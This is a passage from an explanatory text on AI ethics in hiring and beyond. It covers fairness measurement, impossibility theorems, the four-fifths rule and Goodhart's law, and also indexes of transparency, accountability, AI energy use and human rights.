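Following the rule about notices and acting on the value of transparency usually lead employers to do the same thing. An employer that sends a short, clear notice does both. The difference matters when a case is unusual, like the bakery's, or when someone is looking for a way around the rule, like the retailer.

Whether a strict rule or a broader norm works better depends on the decision. An employer that sends 10,000 notices a year should have a rule about them, because the cases are alike and judging each one would waste time. If it gets forty requests a year from disabled applicants for changes to its tests, all different, a norm such as "make reasonable adjustments" will work better than a fixed list. If applicants have disclosed an illness to get extra time, the employer should have a strict rule that its screening system never receives this information.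 Sharing it might help an applicant in some cases, but the harm from a mistake is serious, and a busy recruiter can easily persuade herself that her case is the exception.

Employers, like nearly all organisations, make all three kinds of decision, which is the main reason that working systems combine rules with open-ended norms. The combination also makes each harder to abuse. The British banks could not excuse their conduct by pointing to the detailed rules, because they also had to treat customers fairly. A recruiter who has to record a reason for every rejection cannot so easily justify one by simply calling it fair.

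The duty to notify applicants could also combine them. A regulator could publish a one-page notice in plain words and treat any employer that sends it as having complied. An employer that prefers its own method would have to show that its applicants understood. Most would send the standard page, which is easy to check. The retailer could no longer rely on its 900 words, and the bakery could carry on with its laptop and its hour of questions. An inspector would still have to decide whether the twelve applicants had understood or had only nodded because they wanted the job.

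## Whether compliance can be measured: the case of fairness

An inspector has to infer how well applicants have understood a screening system, for example by asking each of them what the software does with a career gap. Social scientists often face the same problem, because much of what they study, such as intelligence or social class, cannot be observed directly. They have developed ways to check whether a measure captures what it is meant to, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to AI.

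### From a construct to a measure

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they want to measure but cannot observe. They operationalise it by assuming it is linked to something they can observe. A researcher might use income to measure social class, but this would misclassify a rich artist who earns little.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a more serious mismatch. Many American healthcare providers used software to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But Black patients had worse access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients who were just as ill. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because costs understated how much care Black patients needed.

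A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong, so researchers also assess its construct validity, the degree to which it captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which an employer could use to assess software that scores applicants' suitability for a job.

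| Aspect of validity | What it asks | A warning sign in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Experienced recruiters find the top ten baffling |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Scores for nurses ignore how they treat patients |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Scores bear no relation to results on a practical test |
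| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Scores closely follow the wealth of an applicant's neighbourhood |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody fed into it? | High scorers make as many mistakes at work as low scorers |
| Hypothesis | Does it support reasonable theories about the construct? | People who have already done the same job score no better |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Applicants fill their CVs with keywords |

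Fairness is a construct too, and an essentially contested one in Gallie's sense. Some researchers conclude that nobody can validly measure a contested construct until people agree on what it means. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that anyone measuring it state which meaning they are using. An employer can then measure whether its system is fair in a particular sense, but cannot call the result a measurement of fairness in general.

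### Four criteria for fairness between groups

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for maintenance jobs. A screening system selects some of them for interview, and the employer also gives all 200 a one-time practical test. The test shows that 50 of the men and 20 of the women can do the job, perhaps because fewer of the women had the chance to train.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
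| Qualified but rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified but selected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 76 |

Computer scientists would compare the two groups using criteria such as these:

| Criterion | What has to be equal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants whom the system selects | 50% | 20% |
| Equal true-positive rates | The share of qualified applicants whom it selects | 80% | 80% |
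| Equal false-positive rates | The share of unqualified applicants whom it selects | 20% | 5% |
| Equal precision | The share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |

The system meets two of the criteria and fails the other two. A qualified woman has the same chance of an interview as a qualified man, and the women on the interview list are as likely to be qualified as the men. But an unqualified man is four times as likely as an unqualified woman to get an interview, and men get 50 of the 70 interviews.

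Most employers could not fill in the first table, because they never find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job. They can calculate selection rates, and perhaps precision if they follow up the people they interview, but usually not true-positive or false-positive rates. They also need to know which group each person belongs to. Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking people directly, because guessing someone's race or gender from a name or photograph adds errors and can itself cause harm.

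### Why the criteria conflict

The employer could not have fixed the false-positive rates without making something else worse. Three other numbers determine a group's false-positive rate (FPR): the share of the group that is qualified (p), the precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), and the true-positive rate (TPR).

The system selects p × TPR of the group correctly. For every correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at 80% precision is one in four. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the system selects wrongly, and dividing by the unqualified share, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

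FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- For the men, this is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20, or 20%.
- For the women, it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05, or 5%.

The false-positive rates differ only because p differs between the groups. The employer could raise the women's rate to 20% by interviewing 16 unqualified women instead of four, but then only half the women on the list would be qualified. If it wanted demographic parity and interviewed 50 women, at most 20 of them could be qualified, so precision for women could not exceed 40%.

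Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the identity to explain the dispute over the risk-scoring software COMPAS. Journalists had found that its false-positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a high-risk label was about equally precise for both groups. Both claims were accurate. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if precision and true-positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

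Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- A score means the same in each group, so that of the people who score 70%, about 70% turn out to be qualified, whether they are men or women.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
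- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three fairness conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same share of qualified people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system that nearly meets all three must be close to one of these cases.

### What the impossibility results leave open

These theorems show that several particular kinds of equality cannot all be achieved when groups differ and predictions are imperfect. They do not rule out fairness itself, since someone who thinks that only qualified applicants have a claim to equal treatment can aim for equal true-positive rates and ignore the other kinds.

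The theorems also do not settle which criterion to choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. They add that their result applies however the scores are produced, so an employer cannot avoid the conflict by going back to human recruiters. Jacobs and Wallach think that people who argue about these formulas are really arguing about values, and that the mathematics makes the argument harder to follow for the people it affects most. Few job applicants have a view on positive predictive value, but many would have one on whether the employer should interview more women even if that meant more wasted interviews.

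The conflict can also be small. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that many models can satisfy three of the criteria at once if people accept a small margin of error and the groups differ only moderately. Suppose 40 of the women had been qualified instead of 20, and the system had selected 32 of them along with ten unqualified women. Their true-positive rate would be 80%, their false-positive rate 17% and their precision 76%, all within four percentage points of the men's. With only 20 qualified women, keeping their true-positive and false-positive rates within five points of the men's would limit their precision to 59%. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs to come as close as possible to meeting several criteria, including demographic parity.

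The theorems also assume that the qualified people have been counted correctly. COMPAS counted people as reoffending if the police arrested them again, which includes some innocent people and leaves out anyone who reoffended without being arrested. Suppose the practical test in the maintenance example used heavy tools that the job doesn't require, and another 30 women could do the work well. Then 50 men and 50 women were qualified. The system selected only 20 women, so the true-positive rate for women was at most 40%, half that for men. The system seemed to treat qualified men and women alike but was badly biased, and no calculation based on the original test would have revealed it.

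Adding more criteria does not solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, because two groups can match on everything in the list and differ on something else. For instance, a hiring system might select men and women at equal rates but give most of the selected women scores just above the cut-off. These women would be the first to lose out if the employer had fewer vacancies. A checklist detailed enough to rule out every such difference is again subject to the earlier impossibility results.

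It therefore makes sense to use the criteria to look for particular kinds of unfairness, as *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) recommends. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose diabetes with a blood test even though no set of tests could prove that a patient is healthy.

### The four-fifths rule

An employer that has chosen a criterion must still decide how large a gap to tolerate. The best-known answer is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted with three other federal bodies. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the maintenance example, the ratio is 20% to 50%, or 0.4, far below the threshold.

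Under the guidelines, an employer whose ratio is below 0.8 can still defend its system by showing that the system validly predicts who will do the job well. A ratio of 0.8 or above can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged women from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual set of applicants, or if the numbers are small. For example, if an employer interviews five out of ten men and three out of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but interviewing one more woman would have raised it to 0.8.

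Software developers have often adopted the four-fifths threshold without its exceptions. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) complain that researchers turned one part of the law into a general "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness toolkits. An employer whose system passes such a toolkit's test could easily conclude that the system is legal.

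The data cannot establish that 80% is the right threshold. A stricter one would catch more discrimination but also force more innocent employers to defend themselves, and someone has to decide which mistake is worse. Choosing which ratio to use also requires judgement. If a system selects 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.92, well above the threshold, but the system rejects women five times as often as men. The ratio also does not show how many people are affected. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 50% and 42% pass the rule, though 8,000 fewer women than men get an interview. Some lawmakers avoid choosing a threshold. New York City, for example, made employers publish such ratios but set no minimum.

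This judgement is visible in American politics. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the EEOC, found the guidelines unconstitutional. The Office objected that employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and that this pressed them to make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. It would still allow statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. According to the Justice Department, an employer whose aptitude test produces unequal results need only show that the test is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

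The EEOC then moved to withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported that the agency expected to act in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. However, the opinion does not bind the courts, and the 1991 statute on disparate impact still stands. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned employers not to take the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools. Supporters and opponents of the guidelines would calculate the same ratio of 0.4 for the maintenance jobs, but they disagree about whether the employer should have to justify it.

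### What researchers have measured

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of adherence to ethical principles from 257 computing papers, and 46.4% of the measures were about fairness. Nearly nine in ten of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output, and few assessed how people use the system. An employer could test its hiring software thoroughly with measures of the first kind and never notice that recruiters override it mainly when it recommends women.

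Only about 27% of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Without a criterion, an employer whose system scores 0.13 on a bias index may not know whether the score is a concern.

Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that people later experienced. This is partly because of the papers they chose, since computer scientists who propose a new measure rarely go on to interview the people affected, such as rejected applicants. Until someone does that research, the evidence that a better score on these measures means less harm will remain weak.

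The database search covered papers published up to August 2023, so it missed most of the work on measuring fairness in large language models.

### Fairness in language models

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to pick the best CVs. This makes fairness harder to measure, because the same model also writes letters, answers applicants' questions and does thousands of other tasks, and a test of one task may reveal little about the rest.

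Some measures are based on what a model writes. The HONEST score, included in Rismani and colleagues' collection, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain hurtful language. A model could get a perfect score and still rank women's CVs below men's.

A more direct test is to change only the name on a CV and see whether the result changes. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this with more than 500 CVs and three language models that matched them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and women's names in 11%. The next year Jiafu An and colleagues had language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models gave women higher scores than men, but gave Black men lower scores.

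The two studies disagree about women, but both could be right, since they used different models and different tasks. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published finding that "language models" favour one sex, and has to test its own model with its own instructions.

Changing the names on CVs measures only one kind of fairness, that similar people should get similar treatment. A model could ignore names and still mark down career breaks, which more women than men have. Jacobs and Wallach also point out that people disagree about who counts as similar. Two CVs that differ only in the name are clearly similar, but it is much harder to say whether five years as a carer is similar to five years in an office.

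Developers also use language models as judges, for example to rate thousands of another model's answers for bias. This is far cheaper than paying people, but the judge is itself a measuring instrument. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine such judges. A developer could check a judge's reliability by giving it the same answer twice, and its convergent validity by comparing its ratings with those of people from the groups concerned. Agreement with a second language model would be weaker evidence, because both may have learned the same prejudice. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about COMPAS, whose scores would probably match those of any other software that treats arrests as crimes.

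### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, the options that score best are likely to be the ones the measure gets most wrong.

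In 2022, for example, Meta settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of discriminatory advertising. It agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts, and built a system to reduce "variance", the gap between the mix of people who see an advert and the mix it is meant to reach. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real adverts. The system reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw a housing advert for the same money. The settlement allowed this, because compliance was based on how often Meta showed an advert rather than how many different people saw it, and Meta was allowed to reduce disparities by reducing everyone's access.

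The employer with the maintenance jobs could do the same by cutting the number of men it interviews from 50 to 24. If it still interviewed 20 women, the ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.83, which is enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four ways in which targets fail, based on work by Manheim and Garrabrant. All of them could happen in hiring:

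- **Regressional.** The measure differs from the goal, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing luck. A vendor that tests thirty versions of its software and sells the one with the best ratio has probably picked one that happened to suit the test data.
- **Extremal.** The measure works in the normal range but not at the extremes. Raising the ratio from 0.4 to 0.8 may mean removing a real bias, but to hit exactly 1.0 every month, recruiters would have to choose people to fit the number.
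- **Causal.** Changing the measure does not change the goal. If a new advert put off 55 of the unqualified women, the employer would select 20 women out of 45, and the ratio would rise to 0.89 with the same 20 women interviewed.
- **Adversarial.** Someone games the measure. A manager might invite women to interviews for a job he has already promised to a friend.

An employer can catch most of these by also tracking numbers without targets, such as the total numbers of women it interviews and hires. Regulators can also write better targets. The researchers who tested Meta's system designed an alternative that showed housing adverts to more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so the settlement could have required more than a smaller gap.

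## Whether compliance can be measured: transparency, accountability, sustainability and human rights

People usually measure the other four values by counting something easy to observe, such as the documents a company publishes, the logs it keeps, the electricity it uses or the laws a country has passed. These counts can be accurate and still have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the value itself well. For example, a company that publishes many documents isn't transparent if nobody understands them.

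### Transparency

The best-known measure of transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It rates companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

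The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and energy, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. A company can earn one of the points by disclosing how much energy it used to build the model, however high the figure is.

Two researchers score each indicator separately and then discuss disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussion. They then sent the results to the companies, whose corrections and new disclosures raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

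| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six |

The three editions of the index did not measure the same thing, which may explain part of the apparent sharp improvement in transparency and its later collapse. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies publishing new information in the reports they wrote for the index. For 2025 the researchers introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter. A vague description of a model's capabilities used to earn a point, but a company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

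The way the researchers gathered the information also affects the scores. In 2025, reports they compiled themselves scored about half as high as reports companies wrote. Companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway, but the researchers also cannot find unpublished information.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average fell, but cautions readers about the new criteria. The questions that stayed the same provide better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure provided its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

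Each point counts equally, so a company earns as much for publishing a log of changes to its model, which all 13 companies do, as for disclosing how much water it used to train the model, which hardly any do. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. This is fair to small developers that rent their computers, but the public still does not get the figure.

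More fundamentally, disclosing information does not ensure that people find or understand it. For the six companies that did not write reports, the researchers also had an AI agent search for information. On average, it found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators. If specialists overlook that much of what a company has published, an ordinary job applicant has little chance of finding it.

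Most applicants never deal with a model's developer. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the index's highest score ever, but an employer could screen applications with IBM's model without telling anyone. A measure of transparency for applicants would have to test what they know. A researcher could ask them whether software scored them, what information it used and how they can object. If a retailer sent every applicant a notice and 9% of them answered all three questions correctly, its disclosure rate would be 100% and its comprehension rate 9%. Goodhart's law would apply here too, since the retailer might rewrite its notice around the three questions, but applicants would still benefit somewhat from the clearer information.

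### Accountability

Accountability has no comparable index. Organisations can count several related things, but each count can look good even when nobody can hold the employer to account.

| What an auditor can count | A good result in hiring | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Every screening system has a manager responsible for it | The manager answers to nobody outside the company |
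| Logs | The employer can retrieve every decision from the past two years | No tribunal or regulator can demand them |
| Incident reports | The vendor publishes every serious error within a month | The vendor loses nothing by repeating the error |
| Remedies granted | 30 of 40 objections succeed | Another 8,960 rejected applicants did not know that they could object |

Incident reports are especially hard to interpret. Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* reports that documented AI incidents rose by 55% in 2025, to 362. The rise may reflect more harm from AI, wider use of it, or closer scrutiny by journalists. Similarly, a vendor may report no incidents because it is very careful or because it never checks.

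Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires the possibility of consequences. The transparency index's three accountability indicators cover oversight before release, protection for whistle-blowers and commitments to governments. The definition of the oversight indicator allows an internal body and does not mention any power to stop a release, so a company could earn the point with a committee that its chief executive can ignore.

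An auditor could instead start with the forum's powers. She could check whether a regulator can demand the employer's records, require a response to its findings and impose a penalty. These are mostly legal facts that she can look up. It is harder to measure whether the threat of a penalty is real. Suppose a regulator can fine an employer £1 million but investigates only one employer in 10,000 each year. Even if it caught every offender it investigated, the expected fine for an employer that breaks the law would be £100 a year.

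That calculation leaves out embarrassment and lost business, which are also consequences. Counting past fines would not be much better, because a regulator that has never fined anyone may have frightened every employer into obeying the law, or may lack the staff and money to enforce it. It would help to know how many investigations the regulator opens and how often employers change their systems afterwards.

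### Sustainability

Environmental sustainability should be the easiest to measure, because electricity, carbon and water all have units, but deciding what to include is difficult.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. That is roughly what a television uses in nine seconds. For a service that answers a billion prompts a day, the yearly total would be:

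0.24 Wh × 1,000,000,000 × 365 = 87.6 billion Wh, or 87.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

This is about as much as 8,300 American homes use. Google's researchers also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, because many earlier studies had measured something similar. It covers only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres. The yearly total depends heavily on which equipment and data centres the measurement includes.

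| What the figure includes | Wh per prompt | GWh per year at a billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the most efficient data centres | 0.10 | 37 |
| AI chips in all the data centres | 0.14 | 51 |
| Also ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 | 73 |
| Also idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.22 | 80 |
| Also cooling and other overheads | 0.24 | 88 |

None of these figures includes training. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At a billion messages a day, that is 219 GWh a year. Training does not explain all of the difference from Google's figure, because the two estimates cover different services and use different methods. Even a company that reports its training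 energy can leave out most of the energy used in development. At the three companies for which Epoch AI gives figures, the final training run used less than a quarter of the computing power for research and development. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

The calculation also has a statistical problem, because a yearly total requires the mean and Google published a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which makes the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. That is a good reason when the aim is to inform such a user, but it means that 87.6 GWh is probably too low. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a study by Microsoft researchers, estimates that a service answering a billion queries a day uses 0.8 GWh daily. That is a mean of 0.8 Wh per query, although the study's median for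 an ordinary query is about 0.33 Wh. The median rises to 4.32 Wh when a model reasons at length and produces 15 times as much text.

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told Science News in *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* that a rigorous answer would have to be a range. If an employer ran one prompt for each of 10,000 applicants a year, the total might be anywhere from 2.4 kilowatt-hours, using Google's median, to 43, using the figure for long reasoning. An average American home uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day. These figures leave out the energy for building the model, but they suggest that the electricity for running one employer's system is a weak reason for the ban on language models in hiring that van Wynsberghe wanted policymakers to consider.

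### Carbon and water

Carbon figures depend on the energy boundary and also on the method of accounting. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for clean electricity it has bought, which may come from somewhere else. In 2024 Google's average was 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the first method and 94 by the second. Elsworth and colleagues add about 0.01 grams per prompt, mainly for making the hardware. The results for the same 87.6 GWh, in tonnes, are:

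| Source of emissions | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30,200 | 8,200 |
| Mainly making the hardware | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Total | 33,900 | 11,900 |

Leaving out the hardware would reduce the location-based total by about a tenth but the market-based total by almost a third. The hardware figures are also less certain. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the footprint of developing language models, notes that makers of graphics chips do not disclose manufacturing data, so its own estimates are rough.

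Meta is the most extreme example of the difference between the two methods. Wan and colleagues report that it put the emissions from training its Llama 4 models at 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. Location-based accounting is better for estimating the emissions of the grid that the company draws on, but it leaves out any wind farm the company paid for elsewhere. Market-based accounting counts such purchases, but gives full credit even if the wind farm would have existed without them. A company that publishes only one figure is choosing whether its emissions look high or low, so a regulator should ask for both.

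Water figures have a similar problem. At Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, the service would consume 95 million litres a year for cooling. That excludes the water used by power stations, which would add 113 million litres at the 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* assumes. The data centre in that study uses closed-loop cooling and no water on site, so a company with a similar data centre could truthfully report zero if it counted only cooling. A total also doesn't show whether the water came from a wet region or a dry one, which matters more to the people who live there.

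Companies' figures are hard to compare even when each company reports honestly. Mistral, a French developer, reported that a typical response produced 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 45 millilitres of water, about 40 times Google's figure for carbon and 170 times its figure for water. The models probably differ by much less. Mytton explains in *Energy use of AI inference* that Google, Mistral and OpenAI used different measurement boundaries, workloads and units.

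Environmental impact per prompt can also fall while the total rises. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. But according to Ostrovsky, the power data centres require has roughly doubled each year, because people use AI more and developers build larger models. The effect on the climate depends on the total, but most companies do not publish how many prompts they answer, so the figure of a billion in the calculation above had to be assumed.

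### Human rights

In 2012 the UN human rights office published a guide that divides human rights indicators into those that measure what a state has promised, what it does to keep its promises, and what people experience.

| Kind of indicator | What it measures | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Commitments in law and policy | The law forbids discrimination by screening software |
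| Process | Efforts to carry out the commitments | The regulator decides complaints within six months |
| Outcome | How far people enjoy the right | Equally qualified applicants from different ethnic groups get interviews at similar rates |

Structural indicators are the easiest to assess, because a researcher can read the law. Outcome indicators measure the value most directly, but they require data from employers and applicants. A country can do well on structural indicators and badly on outcome indicators, and the two main international tools for AI mostly measure structure and process.

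One of them is UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in December 2022 after member states asked for help judging how ready they were to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains that staff turned the Recommendation's subjects into more specific indicators. Each country then produces a report with UNESCO, and there is no international ranking. According to the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), the assessment found that Cambodia's government was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws but had no final national AI strategy. India's report, published in February 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

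These reports can show a government which laws and institutions it lacks. They are weaker as a test of compliance, partly because governments help produce them. India's IT ministry launched the country's report jointly with UNESCO, and the government's AI programme helped develop it. It is also odd to measure readiness when employers and ministries are already using AI. The UN Development Programme takes up this problem in *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), which draws on 26 of its own country assessments.

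The other tool, the Global Index on Responsible AI, does rank countries. Its first edition covered 138 countries and 19 subjects, according to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). The second, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries, with data up to September 2025. The index's publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, explains in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that researchers turned the UNESCO and OECD texts, among others, into indicators and hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence. The indicators cover government policy, the work of civil society and the conditions that support both.

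The average score was about 35 out of 100, and Norway came first with 74.66. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between having a law or policy and implementing it, and found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. Governments seem more willing to regulate others than themselves, since about 58% of countries had a framework on transparency but only 18% required public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. On sustainability, only 27% of countries had a framework on AI's environmental effects, and most of those frameworks were not binding.

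Evidence of implementation can be a budget, a training programme or a consultation, so it is still mainly about process. A country could earn credit for training its labour inspectors without anyone checking whether employers had stopped discriminating.

Averages are a particular problem for human rights because a good result on one right does not compensate for the violation of another. Suppose an index gives five subjects equal weight, and a country scores 80 on four of them but zero on public services because its welfare agency uses software that unlawfully cuts off disabled people's benefits. Its average of 64 would put it just ahead of Brazil, which came eleventh in the 2026 ranking. In the actual ranking, Kenya and Ghana scored above average, although the Global Center also reports documented cases of "unacceptable-risk AI" in both countries.

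Averages across people hide violations in the same way. An employer might interview applicants of every religion at the same rate, but one of its managers might still have rejected a woman because she wears a headscarf. She would have a strong case even though the statistics showed no disparity. An index can partly deal with this by reporting serious violations separately from the score, or by capping the score of any country that has one. The Global Center reports credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. But researchers can count only the violations they hear about, so a country with a free press may look worse than one where people are afraid to complain.

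### Composite scores and raters who disagree

Investors have long used scores that combine many values. Rating agencies sell environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies, and many funds use them to choose shares. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six of these agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that their ratings had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at more than 0.9.

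Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement, where agencies assess the same thing with different indicators, accounted for 56%. For example, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in scope, where one agency includes a subject that another leaves out, accounted for 38%. Differences in weight, such as how much labour practices matter compared with carbon emissions, accounted for only 6%. The six agencies would therefore have disagreed almost as much even if they had agreed on how much each subject matters.

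They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it higher in others too. This suggests that overall impressions influence scores that are supposed to be separate.

AI ratings already disagree in similar ways. Nine days after the Global Index came out, a Chinese research centre published a ranking of countries on AI governance that put the United States first and China second (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). In the Global Index, the United States scored 53 and China 44, and neither was in the top ten. Much of the disagreement probably comes from scope, since the Chinese centre also looked at balanced growth and at sharing the benefits of AI, but officials in either country can still quote whichever ranking they prefer.

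Ratings of companies agree somewhat better, at least at the extremes. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Anthropic came first, xAI seventh and Mistral last. The 2025 transparency index also put Anthropic well above xAI and Mistral, though the institute was rating safety and based its grades partly on what companies disclose.

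Businesses now sell composite scores for AI as well. Shashoua (2026) describes the AIQ Score, which rates an organisation's governance of AI from 0 to 200 using 250 data points and was partly inspired by credit ratings. The comparison is optimistic, since no single event shows that a company has been unethical with AI. Credit ratings agree largely because they all try to predict the same event, a failure to repay a debt, and everyone can see later whether it happened.

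There is little reason to expect AI ethics ratings to agree better than ESG ratings did. Suppose a vendor of screening software publishes ten reports of errors it has found. One rater measures accountability by how much a vendor discloses and raises the vendor's score. Another measures it by the number of errors and lowers the score. They agree on the facts and on how important accountability is, so changing the weights would not resolve their disagreement.

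Raters agree much more easily on a single, narrow question. The two scorers of the transparency index agreed nearly nine times out of ten, but they belonged to one team and used the same definitions. Rival raters could reach similar agreement on energy if they adopted a common boundary for measuring it, and on logs or appeals if they defined what counts. Agreement on fairness and human rights would be harder. An employer comparing two vendors would therefore do better to ask for the separate results and the definition behind each than to choose software because it scored 150 points instead of 140.

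## How conflicts between values are settled, and by whom

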